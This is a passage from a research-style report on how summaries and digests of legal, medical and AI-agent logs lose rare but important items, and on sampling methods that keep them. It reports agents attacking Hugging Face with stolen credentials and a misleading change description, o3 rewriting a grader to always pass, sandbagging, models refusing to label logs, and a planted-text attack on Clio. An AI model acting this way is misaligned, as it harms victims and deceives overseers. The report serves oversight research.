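The closest match to the problem of rare and important content comes from law. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 language models summarise 100 US civil rights cases. The longest records ran to around 512,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), about sixteen times as long as the shortest. The researchers compared the models' summaries with existing expert summaries of every case, using an expert-designed checklist of 26 items, such as the filing date, the judge's name and the terms of any settlement.

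Models left things out more often than they made things up. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, scored 66.6% precision and 55.3% recall on the checklist. The five best models all scored above 0.6 out of 1 on basic facts about the case, but below 0.2 on settlements, monitoring and related cases. Settlement terms appeared in only 8 of the 100 cases, and monitoring information in 15. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 on filing dates and 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 on the three kinds of settlement detail.

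The study treated these facts as important by including them in its checklist, and the models had the checklist definitions in their instructions. A dangerous act in a log is more likely to be left out, because nobody may have thought to ask about it. Experts don't anticipate everything in law either, since 78% of their summaries contained facts that fit none of the 26 checklist items, with 6.8 such facts on average.

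Rarity probably explains only part of this. Settlement details usually come near the end of the documents, while the names of the parties recur throughout. A summary can easily omit a fact that appears briefly in one place, as CoRank's did with North Carolina's first chikungunya case. The models also did worse in general on items with several parts. When a record was too long for a model, Dou and colleagues cut the ends off documents, which could have removed some settlements from the input. This can't explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's result, because that model accepts up to a million tokens.

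When a model read each record in pieces of 16,000 tokens and looked for one checklist item at a time, recall was on average 28.2 percentage points higher than in the summaries from the five best models, and 36.6 points higher for settlements. The records evidently contained evidence that the usual way of summarising them had missed.

The gain in recall came with more false entries, because a wrong value recorded early tended to stay on the list as the model read on. The best model reading in pieces scored 38.8 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 46.9 for GPT-4.1 given the whole record at once. A reviewer looking for rare dangers might well accept more false entries in exchange for higher recall, provided someone has time to check them.

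Only eight cases contained settlement terms, so the exact scores are uncertain. All 12 models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Omissions in medical notes

Medical studies provide the best evidence on whether summaries omit important details, because doctors can judge how a missing detail might affect a patient. A good medical note leaves out pleasantries, hesitations and repetition. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls an omission critical if it could plausibly change a diagnosis, a treatment or the urgency of care. Its examples include leaving out an allergy, a changed dose or a negative finding that had ruled out a serious disease.

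The largest count comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had a language model write notes for 25 mock consultations with a family doctor, using 18 versions of the instructions or steps, which produced 450 notes. Two doctors from a group of 50 checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

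The transcripts contained 49,590 sentences. The doctors marked 1,712 of them (3.45%) as relevant but missing from the note. They judged 286 of these omissions (16.7%) to be major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. That is roughly two for every three notes. The 3.45% makes the notes look more complete than they were, because the total includes small talk that no doctor would want to keep.

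More than half of the major omissions were about the patient's current problem, 35% were about medical, family or social history, and 10% were about the plan and the information given to the patient.

The instructions made a large difference. One set of 25 notes had 24 major omissions. A revised prompt that asked, among other things, for high detail and all important negative findings reduced this to 10. When the model instead extracted a list of facts first and wrote the note from that list, major omissions rose to 47. This seems to conflict with the gain from reading court records in pieces. A likely reason is that the legal method searched every piece for specific items, while the medical one made a general list, and the note could not include anything missing from that list.

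Commercial products also leave out information. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven AI scribes on eight consultations performed by actors. These programs listen to a consultation and write the note. Omissions made up 83.8% of all errors and included details of family history, smoking and medication.

Four doctors rated how serious each error was on a five-point scale. Only 5.3% of omissions reached the top two levels, compared with 18.8% of invented statements. But omissions were so common that they accounted for 60% of the serious errors, so a team that checked only for false statements would have missed most of them.

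AI-written notes from real appointments also left things out. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 trial in which physicians rated 356 AI-written notes from their own appointments. They found omissions in 64 notes, or 18%, and considered seven of these a serious risk if nobody corrected them. One note left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed. Another left out a conversation about weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. The physicians worked largely from memory, typically about four hours after the appointment, so they may have missed omissions of things they had also forgotten.

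In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to summarise 100 emergency department visits. Doctors found that 47 of the summaries left out relevant information, most often a finding from the physical examination. The average potential for harm was low, but a senior physician judged that two of the omissions could lead to permanent harm. One summary didn't mention that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response for a stroke, and the other left out a measurement of pressure inside the eye.

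These cases resemble the backup deletions more than anything in the Twitter data. The missing details were important by the doctors' standard, and each may have taken up only a few words in a long note. It is less clear whether they were rare in the sense that matters for clustering, because the studies classify omissions by seriousness and subject rather than by rarity. Some omitted details, such as a stroke alert, are uncommon, but summaries also leave out common ones, such as a current medication.

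More recent studies still find omissions. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* evaluates a tool at a Dutch hospital and reports that 6.8% of the AI-written summaries scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Half of these left out the course of the patient's illness in hospital, which is central information, so the summaries lost common material as well as rare material.

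*OmitEHR* (2026) reports the highest count of omissions, using a program built to look for them. The program learns from past hospital records which sentences clinicians usually carry over into their own summaries, then lists any such sentences that an AI-written summary doesn't cover. Across 25 hospital admissions, it found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two clinicians confirmed as meaningful, compared with 3.3 for a system based on language models. The difference suggests that counts of omissions depend a good deal on how thorough the search is. The program may also miss details that clinicians have rarely had reason to include, because it could give them low scores.

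Medical summaries also keep far more of the original text than a log digest. GPT-4's summaries of the emergency notes had a median length of 235 words, more than a quarter of the notes' median of about 800, while a 50-sentence digest of the example log keeps 0.5% of it. Even with the extra room, GPT-4 left out relevant information in almost half the cases.

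## How do AI developers and evaluators condense logs today?

AI developers and evaluators mostly use language models to summarise, label or score each transcript. A person then reviews the results and opens the transcripts that seem important. None of the main systems relies on extractive summaries, although Anthropic's Clio clusters text much as the methods above do.

### Clio and common patterns of use

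Anthropic uses Clio to study what people do with its Claude models. A language model first answers a short question about each conversation, such as what task the user asked for (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024, *Clio*). Clio turns the answers into embeddings and groups them with k-means. A model then writes a title and a summary for each cluster, and Clio arranges thousands of clusters under broader headings. Analysts see a map or a tree of the titles, which can show each cluster's size or share of refusals, and don't read the conversations.

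Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the broad categories with 94% accuracy. But that figure is an average over all the conversations, so misplacing every member of a category that made up 0.1% of the set would lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The first step already discards a lot of detail. In the transcript where an agent freed space on a server, it also deleted a backup it had been told to keep. If the question is what task the user asked for, the answer is something like "free up disk space on a server", which is also the answer for a clean-up that went well. That answer omits the deletion, so the deletion is lost before the clustering starts. An analyst could ask instead whether the model did anything the user had forbidden, but would have to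 think of that question beforehand.

Titling the clusters loses more information. The model that writes each title reads a sample of the cluster's conversations and looks for common themes. If it reads 50 of 1,000 conversations, a single dangerous one has a 5% chance of being sampled, and even then it would not be a common theme.

### Why small clusters disappear

Clio removes small clusters because they could identify a person, a small business or a village. It keeps a cluster only if it has enough conversations and enough separate accounts. Anthropic also instructs the models to leave out private details, and another model deletes any cluster summary that still contains some. The rule about accounts protects a user who has discussed an illness in hundreds of conversations, but it also hides a lone user who has spent as many on something dangerous.

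When Anthropic runs Clio for safety purposes, it switches off the size limits and the privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. K-means still forms the clusters, though, and it can merge a very small group into a larger neighbour, as it could with the deletions in the example log. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio doesn't help to find behaviour that is rare but could do serious harm, for example one isolated case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

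Clio is much better at finding repeated misuse. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the size of the cluster revealed the operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's automated safety classifiers. A model rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and the team compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures correlated at 0.71. The mismatches showed that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and that they wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons.

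An average per cluster can reveal a kind of error that happens often, but it is a poor way to find a single bad conversation. One conversation rated 5 among 499 rated 1 gives an average of

(499 × 1 + 5) / 500 = 1.008

which no analyst would notice.

### What the privacy studies found

Two studies from 2026 tested whether summaries of clusters protect users. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested summaries that quote examples from each cluster, which makes them small extractive digests. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics, planted unique strings such as invented email addresses in about 60% of them, and clustered the conversations with k-means. The summaries revealed at least one planted string for 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Mehta concludes that nobody should use extractive summaries in published statistics about conversations.

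Mehta also reports that the summaries contained only 51 of the 1,835 planted instances, or 2.8%. This figure matters more to a safety reviewer, because recall would have been the same if the planted strings had been dangerous commands. Quoting a few lines from every cluster exposes somebody's private details almost every time, yet still leaves out nearly all the specific items a reviewer might be looking for.

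Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and had a program blank out anything that looked like an identifier. The leaks fell to zero, but the size limit cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The 22 missing clusters held 136 of the planted instances, or about 7%, and probably a similar share of the conversations. Mehta tested both defences together, so we don't know whether blanking out identifiers would have been enough on its own.

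In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio. They ran it on invented medical conversations mixed with real chats on other subjects. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and added conversations designed to land in the same cluster as the patient's. This exposed the patient's medical history in up to 65% of cases, with almost no wrong answers. The model that checks summaries for private details missed major leaks.

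Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring further protections. Clio is now called Anthropic Insights, and in August 2026 the company presented a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies with it. The testers Anthropic hired to look for privacy failures could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not cover an outsider who plants conversations, as their attack requires.

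So a minimum cluster size hides rare events, and it protects users less than one might hope. The attack also matters for safety reviews in general, because it worked by placing text in the logs that influenced the models summarising them. An agent writes much of its own log, so it could influence a summarising model in the same way. A program that only compares embeddings doesn't follow instructions in the text, although enough junk lines could still fill its digest.

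### Summaries of summaries

In February 2025, Anthropic described a second system, which examines individual users more closely. Anthropic had introduced it for the launch of computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a desktop computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, explains that a model first summarises each interaction, meaning one prompt and its reply. The prompt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, including screenshots. The summary is a few hundred tokens long and records what the user seemed to want and any real-world effects.

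A model then reads hundreds of these summaries at once, usually all from the same user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report cites representative interactions, so a reviewer can open the originals. It also assigns any harm to one of several tiers, which staff use to decide which reports to read.

The second stage is meant to catch harms that only become visible across many requests, such as click farms. A single request to click a button could equally come from someone testing a website, but a model that reads hundreds of summaries from one account has some chance of distinguishing a click farm from a tester.

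Sumers and colleagues also gave the summarising model a list of known harms and told it to flag anything else that was overtly harmful. The model flagged attempts to buy materials for explosives, which the list did not cover. This is an advantage over a keyword search, but it is only one example, and the attempted purchases looked alarming in themselves, unlike the backup deletions.

#### What the human ratings measured

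Staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of these summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. A summary passed if its rating was "Mostly" or better, so a passing summary could still have minor gaps.

These are good results, but they don't measure recall of rare harms. Suppose ten interactions in 10,000 contain a dangerous act, and the summaries omit all ten acts but are otherwise perfect. Staff would rate 99.9% of the summaries complete, and recall would be zero. Measuring recall requires a set of interactions already known to be dangerous. The sample included some interactions from internal testers who were trying to misuse the system, which helps, but Sumers and colleagues don't report a separate rating for those.

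The second-stage reports are harder to check. A reviewer started with the report and, if it seemed to show a violation, read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. This is a sensible way to catch false accusations, but the reviewer had no reason to look further if a report made a dangerous user look harmless. Sumers and colleagues calculated precision and recall for the harm tiers, but the human judgments they used for comparison had also started from the reports.

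The summaries are also very short. A 300-token summary of a 300,000-token interaction keeps 0.1% of its length, while the 50-sentence digest of the example log keeps 0.5%. An abstractive summary can fit more information into the same length than copied sentences can, but anything the first summary omits cannot appear in the second. The citations help only if the report gives someone a reason to follow them.

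### Scanners and reading tools

Evaluators more often use scanners. Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI built with Meridian Labs, can run them on thousands of transcripts in parallel. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, calls to unavailable tools, and signs that a model has recognised it is being tested. Users can write their own scanners, and AISI recommends checking the results against human labels.

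A scanner produces a result for each transcript it reads, and that result doesn't depend on how many other transcripts are similar. If it flags three transcripts in 10,000, all three appear in the results table, and a reviewer can sort them to the top. A digest made by clustering and ranking might leave out the same three, because they would be ranked against thousands of routine items.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has several models review each transcript for cheating. Each model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI counts a detection if the average score is at least 5. The message numbers, much like copied sentences, direct the reader to the evidence. Averaging is less suitable for rare dangers, because low scores can outweigh a single high one. If three models give scores of 10, 2 and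 2, the average is 4.7, so CAISI doesn't count a detection.

#### Transect

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) is designed to explain how a long run unfolded, which a single scanner result doesn't do. It builds on Inspect Scout and places the results of many scanners on one timeline. Some scanners extract recorded facts, such as when an operator sent a message or when the agent started a sub-agent (another agent that does part of the work). Others use a language model to label what the agent was doing, with categories the evaluators choose in advance. A reviewer can click on any label and read the part of the transcript behind it.

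Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate the tool on one run, in which an agent had to research and write a machine-learning paper. The run produced about 13 million tokens, which would take a person about 650 hours to read, assuming three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. The timeline shows a long opening phase of permissions and setup, then building and testing, then mostly drafting and reviewing the manuscript.

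It also shows which behaviours seem to be missing. The judging model labelled only two of the lead agent's 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. Perhaps the agent rarely formed hypotheses, or the scanner missed them because each output received only one main label. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that a behaviour was absent. The judging model labelled each output five times and gave the same label every time for about 82% of them, though it could have repeated the same mistake.

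The single label would probably hide the backup deletions, because an output that fixes a bug, runs a test and deletes a folder would probably be labelled as debugging. Sub-agents are a bigger problem. They generated 89% of the tokens, and Transect labels them by their instructions, which may differ from what they did. A sub-agent that was told to clear some space and deleted a backup would appear on the timeline as a clean-up job.

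Pilditch and colleagues added a scanner, which they describe as a prototype, to follow files that agents shared. It found 922 cases in which one agent session read something that another had written, but the purpose of 558 remained unclear. It also missed some shell commands and direct messages between agents.

#### Docent

Transluce built Docent to search long transcripts for broken tasks, faults in an agent's setup and unexpected behaviour. A user can ask a question about a whole collection of transcripts and trace the answer to its source. Zhang used Docent to produce the counts of overselling and monitor evasion given earlier.

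Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) gives an example of what this adds beyond a summary. In Transluce's runs of a test of command-line tasks, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 11.4 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex. Docent compared failed runs by one model with successful runs by the other on the same task, and in under an hour it traced the difference to time limits. The newer model timed out in 49% of its runs and the older one in 29%. On tasks where neither timed out, the newer model scored 7 points higher.

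A summary of either model's transcripts alone would have been less useful, since the explanation came from comparing the two. The cause was present in almost half the runs, so this is good evidence that Docent can explain common failures quickly, but not much of a test of whether it can explain rare ones.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The hardest published test of using machines to read logs came after July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes how two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened.

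The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, estimates that the transcripts alone are as long as roughly 10,000 novels. At 80,000 words per novel, one person would need about 27 years of full-time work to read them. The investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, which cost about $400,000, or around $300 per transcript, including the work on the message board.

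#### Choosing which transcripts to read

Before any model could analyse the transcripts, someone had to choose them from a test that had launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI first provided about 285, found by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search for the message board's address, which returned 1,196 transcripts.

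The two sets overlapped and together came to about 1,300. This implies the first set contained about 180 of the 1,196, or roughly 15%. Even a perfect summary of the first set would have left out most of the agents involved.

To check the larger set, METR randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and tried to find the action that produced each one. It concluded that agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many of the transcripts had small gaps, so METR could read a bit over 90% of the activity.

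This check was possible because the board was a second record of the same events. A company that holds only transcripts has no such record to compare them with. The check also could not detect agents that never posted on the board. METR knew that some agents had exchanged files elsewhere, although it believes this was a small part of the total.

Even within the first set, the investigators often scanned a random 10 to 30 transcripts to save time. A sample of that size is enough to study something most of the agents did. But if only three of the 285 transcripts had contained a particular behaviour, a sample of 30 would have had about a 28% chance of including at least one of them.

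#### Errors in the machine analysis

The models wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, so the investigators again had more text than they could read. METR found that the reports were hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

Some of the analysis was wrong. A model left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another model reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects there are errors it never found.

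The models also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One of those agents had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the change look harmless. The first model's write-up did not make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. METR had a second model review the case, and its review suggested that the first model might have exaggerated, partly because the agent had approval from "the board", which was the other agents on the message board.

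Copying sentences from the source might not have prevented this, because the source included the description that the agent had written to mislead. A digest that quoted the description but left out the change itself would have misled the reader just as much.

METR also could not rule out deliberate deception by GPT-5.6 Sol, because other copies of the model had taken part in the incident, but it found no specific case. It believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI.

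### How much model auditors catch

METR had no answer key, so it could not calculate how much the models had missed. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) used human labels as an answer key, testing how well five models could find misbehaviour that METR's reviewers had already labelled in agent transcripts. The two most relevant types here are reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do.

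At a 5% false-positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 model had changed the function that graded its work to always give a pass. It had explained this in its written reasoning, which must have made the auditors' job easier. Researchers created most of the sandbagging cases by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing those instructions out of its reasoning.

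A false-positive rate of 5% sounds low, but it produces a lot of false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 100,000 transcripts include ten cases of sandbagging:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging (10) | 8 | 2 |
| Harmless (99,990) | about 5,000 | about 94,990 |

Only about one in 626 flagged transcripts is a real case. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need 83 hours to review them all, and would still miss two real cases.

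Hall and Thompson draw a similar conclusion. They consider the auditors extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every case. The first half of this holds only for behaviour that is reasonably common. The usual estimate is

share of bad transcripts = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

An evaluator might believe the false-positive rate is 5.0% when it is really 5.1%, with recall at 80%. If 2% of the transcripts are bad, the evaluator's estimate would be about 2.1%, which is close enough. If 0.01% are bad, the estimate would be about 0.14%, or fourteen times too high. For the rarest behaviours described earlier, the estimate would mostly reflect a tiny error in the false-positive rate.

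Some models also refuse to label logs. Hall and Thompson tried two further models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, and both refused. They suspect a different prompt would have solved this, but they wanted to keep METR's original wording. METR had similar trouble until OpenAI let it use GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity filters. Logs of dangerous behaviour contain a lot of dangerous text, so models may refuse to read the transcripts that matter most.

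### Reading everything or selecting by similarity

The server transcript shows how these approaches differ. The table gives the most a reviewer could reasonably expect to see of the deleted backup, based on how each method works.

| Method | What reaches the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Clio, asking what the user wanted | A cluster title about freeing disk space |
| Hierarchical summarization | The deletion and a citation, if the first summary recorded it |
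| Scanner for breaches of the user's instructions | The transcript and the message numbers, if the model flags it |
| Extractive digest | One of the commands, if the selection rule keeps it |

A model that reads the transcript can connect the deletion with the instruction to keep the backup, which a similarity score between two sentences can't do. Having a model read the transcript is the better choice for a danger that someone can describe in advance.

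Hall and Thompson's results aren't directly comparable with the digest calculations, because their auditors could flag 5% of the harmless transcripts, while a digest of 50 sentences from 10,000 shows the reviewer only 0.5% of the log. An auditor limited to flagging 0.5% would catch fewer cases. A fair comparison would give both methods the same human reading time, and nobody appears to have published one.

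Cost is now a weaker reason to rely on similarity. Clio has a model read every conversation at a twentieth of a cent each, while METR spent around $300 per transcript and did not fully trust the result. Asking a model one question about each log is affordable even for very large collections, but investigating every log as deeply as a serious incident requires is not.

Grouping logs by similarity has the clear advantage of needing no question. Anthropic did this after the launch of computer use and before the 2024 US elections. A model picked out the conversations on the subject, and Clio then grouped them so staff could look for harms nobody had predicted. Anthropic also clusters conversations that its safety classifiers have already flagged. With 5,000 false alarms, this could save a reviewer a lot of time, because many will repeat the same mistake, like the Dungeons & Dragons statistics.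 But the eight real cases would be a small group among the flagged transcripts, so whether the reviewer saw them would again depend on how the program treats small groups.

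## Which changes to the selection keep rare behaviour in view?

No single change keeps every kind of rare item in a digest. Giving each cluster the same number of places keeps a small group that resembles nothing else, and a separate list of outliers can preserve a lone odd line. Catching a dangerous line that looks routine requires a scanner that reads it in context. The calculations in this section are original and use the example log with the same simple similarities as before.

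### Equal places for every cluster

Under this rule, a cluster's share of the digest no longer grows with its size:

places for cluster i = min(number of sentences in cluster i, σ)

The program uses the same σ for every group, set so that the places add up to the budget. The example log has 21 groups and a budget of 50 places, so every group gets two places and eight groups get a third. The digest therefore contains at least two of the three backup deletions.

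Las-Casas, Mace and colleagues (2018), in *Weighted Sampling of Execution Traces*, treat this rule as the ideal for sampling the records that servers make as they handle requests. They don't know the clusters in advance, so they arrange the records in a tree that puts similar ones on neighbouring branches. To pick a record, the program starts at the root and takes either branch with equal probability at each fork until it reaches a single record. A rare type with its own branch near the root is picked about as often as a common one.

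The tree method was tested on batches of 100 runs of a data-processing job, some of which failed because one machine had too little memory. The program kept 15 runs from each batch. Random sampling kept failures only in proportion to their numbers, while the tree method was about equally likely to pick a failure or a normal run until the failures ran out. This is encouraging, but the test had only two kinds of run to tell apart, and even the rarest failures made up 1% of a batch, about 33 times the share of the deletions in the example log. If the tree for the example log were balanced, the deletions would have a branch four or five levels down, and 50 draws would have a roughly 80% to 96% chance of reaching it.

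A cap on each group is a weaker version of the same idea, because it limits the large groups without reserving places for the small ones. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), which studies 345,667 agent runs, samples at most 30 runs from each group. A cap of 30 would shrink the example log to 603 sentences, and 50 random picks from those would include a deletion 23% of the time, up from 1.5%.

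Giving each cluster an equal number of places leaves out some detail about common behaviour, which is usually a worthwhile trade-off. The bigger problem is that the rule works only if there are at least as many places as clusters and the clusters match the real groups. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a security company's tool for clustering agents' steps, and lists the tool's reliance on correct clusters as a limitation. Long steps are hard to cluster, partly because they can contain blocks of code that have little to do with what the analyst wants to compare.

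Sometimes a team can group records by something the log already contains. *Gleaner* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) groups server records by the entry point through which each request arrived and, in normal periods, divides the budget evenly between entry points. A team could group an agent's log by tool or command name in the same way. Delete commands would then have a guaranteed share of the budget, though harmless deletions would compete with dangerous ones for it.

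### Merging repeats into one line with a count

The program can merge similar lines instead of choosing between them. For 5,000 similar test results, it would print one followed by "and 4,999 similar lines". In the example log, perfect merging would leave 21 lines, which would all fit in the 50-line digest.

The count makes silent dropping less likely. It also reveals harms that consist of repetition, such as a click farm's requests.

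Merging too much can hide rare behaviour. If the program replaced file paths with placeholders, the digest might show only "266 delete commands", even though three of them removed a backup. A safer version merges only the repeats and prints the unusual values beside the count, such as "266 delete commands, 3 of them in /srv/backup". The program still has to identify which values are unusual, and with hundreds of different paths the line would become very long.

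Real records also don't merge as neatly as the example. Yang and colleagues collected 1.47 million server records, which contained about 285,000 distinct patterns even with placeholders. That reduction of about five to one saves storage but leaves far too much for a person to read.

### A separate list of outliers

An outlier list reserves some places in the summary for the lines farthest from their neighbours. It can keep a single strange command, which CoRank could never select and HDBSCAN would label as noise.

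A program that ranks log lines by their distance to the nearest neighbour can miss rare lines that resemble each other. In the example log, each of the three deletions is 0.63 from the other two, which is also the distance between two test results, so the deletions would rank no higher than routine lines. If the program used the third-nearest neighbour, the deletions would score 1.41 and every routine line would still score 0.63, so all three deletions would go to the top. Using the tenth-nearest neighbour would catch isolated groups of up to ten lines.

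A program also needs a way to leave a line unclustered. Dar's simplest method puts each new step in the closest cluster, however poor the match. In a newer option, which Dar still calls experimental, a model chooses among written descriptions of the clusters or answers "none of these". The steps that get this answer are good candidates for an outlier list.

The drawback is that junk can rank just as high. The 200 garbled lines from the earlier example would tie with the three deletions for the top rank, and ten lines picked at random from those 203 would include a deletion only 14% of the time. A filter for garbled text would help, but it could also remove commands that an agent had encoded to hide what they did.

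### Letting a reviewer steer the search

Rare-category detection relies on a person to identify junk. The program shows the person a few odd items and uses the person's labels to select what to show next.

*Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection* (Pelleg and Moore, 2004) gives the example of an astronomer searching a huge set of sky images. Known theories explain 99.9% of the objects. Of the rest, 99% are boring anomalies such as satellite trails and sensor faults, so only one object in 100,000 is worth investigating. Once the astronomer has labelled a few satellite trails, the program can treat them as a known class and search the other objects.

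Showing the strangest items first works badly when the interesting ones resemble each other. Pelleg and Moore illustrate this with 2,000 points in the shape of an X and 100 more in a small circle. The tips of the X fit the program's model worst, so the expert would have to label nearly all of them before seeing a point from the circle. Their solution, Interleave, models the data as a mixture of overlapping groups and selects the worst-fitting members of each group, so small groups are represented too. The program refits the groups after each round of labels.

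In a catalogue of 1.4 million sky objects, the smallest class had 24 members. An expert would have had to label only 250 objects before seeing one of them, compared with about 57,600 on average under random sampling.

*Nearest-Neighbor-Based Active Learning for Rare Category Detection* (He and Carbonell, 2007) describes a program that looks for sudden changes in density instead. For each item, the program counts the neighbours within a small radius and compares that count with the counts of nearby items. A tight group inside a thinly spread class produces a sharp jump, and the program shows the item with the largest jump to a person for labelling. If the person assigns it to a class they have already seen, the program widens the comparison and tries again. It also skips items very close to labelled ones, so it doesn't keep returning to the same group.

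The table shows how many labels each method needed to find at least one member of every class in two standard datasets.

| Dataset | Items | Classes | Size of smallest class | He and Carbonell | Interleave | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 4,177 | 20 | About 14 | 125 | 280 | 483 |
| Shuttle | 4,515 | 7 | About 6 | 87 | 140 | 512 |

He and Carbonell's method needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on Abalone, and about a sixth as many on Shuttle. The results for Interleave are less consistent. Pelleg and Moore found that random sampling seemed to do best on Abalone in the long run, but Interleave clearly beat random sampling in He and Carbonell's tests.

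It is unclear how well this would work on logs. The datasets had 7 to 33 numeric columns, while a text embedding typically has hundreds of dimensions. He and Carbonell's method also needs an estimate of each rare class's size. Small errors do little harm (estimates 10% too low required one extra label on Abalone), but a safety reviewer may not know whether a dangerous class exists at all, and would not know when to stop searching.

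Labels on logs also take longer. If a reviewer has to spend two minutes reading the transcript to decide whether a deletion was allowed, 125 labels take more than four hours. Still, even one round of feedback could help. A reviewer could read 25 sentences, mark the garbled lines and harmless clean-ups as boring, and have the program use those marks to choose the other 25.

Later work applies the idea to text. *Transfer and Active Learning for Dissonance Detection* (2023) looks for statements in which a person's beliefs conflict. These are so rare that annotators have to label about 1,000 examples to find 50. The method starts with a model trained on similar tasks, and people then label the items to which the model gives the highest probability of belonging to the rare class. For agent logs, the starting model could be trained on transcripts of known misbehaviour from safety tests. *An effective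 framework for characterizing rare categories* (He, Tong and Carbonell, 2012) addresses the next problem, how to describe a rare class compactly. A good description would help a reviewer who has found one backup deletion to find the other two.

### Giving an important category extra places

If a team already knows which small category matters, it can sample that category more heavily. Dubois and colleagues give the example of mental health crises that make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations but are critical to the assessment. A random sample of 50 conversations would contain two or three of them. Reserving ten of the 50 places for them gives the reviewer about four times as many.

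Like the fairness quotas for tweets, this requires someone to know which category each item belongs to, and the category has to be narrow. Suppose the example log contains 266 deletions, of which 263 are harmless and three are dangerous, and the team reserves ten places for delete commands. Ten deletions chosen at random would include a dangerous one only 11% of the time. Reserving the places for deletions outside temporary folders would work much better, but someone would have to think of that category.

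Extra places for one category also leave fewer for the others. When an alarm goes off, Yang and colleagues give the affected entry points up to three times the average share, but they cap the boost, for example at half the budget for that period. A similar limit would stop one noisy category from filling a digest. Readers also need to know about the extra places, because otherwise a deliberately large sample of crises makes them look more common than they are.

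### Weighting sentences by estimated harm

A harm weight is more flexible than a fixed category. The program could multiply each sentence's similarity-based reward in Lin and Bilmes's diversity term by an estimate of how harmful the sentence is. With one cluster per group, if deletions have a weight of 16 and everything else has a weight of 1, the program picks its first deletion 46th instead of 836th.

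This assumes the program knows exactly which sentences are dangerous. Suppose a scanner assigns the weights and also flags 5% of the harmless sentences. About 250 test results and 13 sentences from each smaller routine group then also have a weight of 16. The program picks the first deletion only after all of these false alarms, at about pick 500. A larger weight doesn't help, because it raises the weight of the false alarms by the same factor. The weights have to rank a real danger above most of the false alarms, which a yes-or-no flag can't do.

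Experiments with simple weights have given mixed results. Yang and colleagues score each server record by adding 5 for a failed operation, 2 for an error message and 1 for a warning, plus an extra amount for unusual delays. They sampled 1% of the records from 161 deliberately caused faults, with and without these scores, and passed the samples to programs that diagnose the cause. One program's top answer was right in 19% of cases with the scores and 14% without. Another did about as well either way, at 56% and 57%.

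Selecting by anomaly score alone, with no grouping and no reward for diversity, covered only 18% of the entry points, compared with 70% for random sampling. The method repeatedly selected from whichever entry points were failing at the time. A digest that ranked log sentences only by estimated harm could similarly fill up with one type of alarm.

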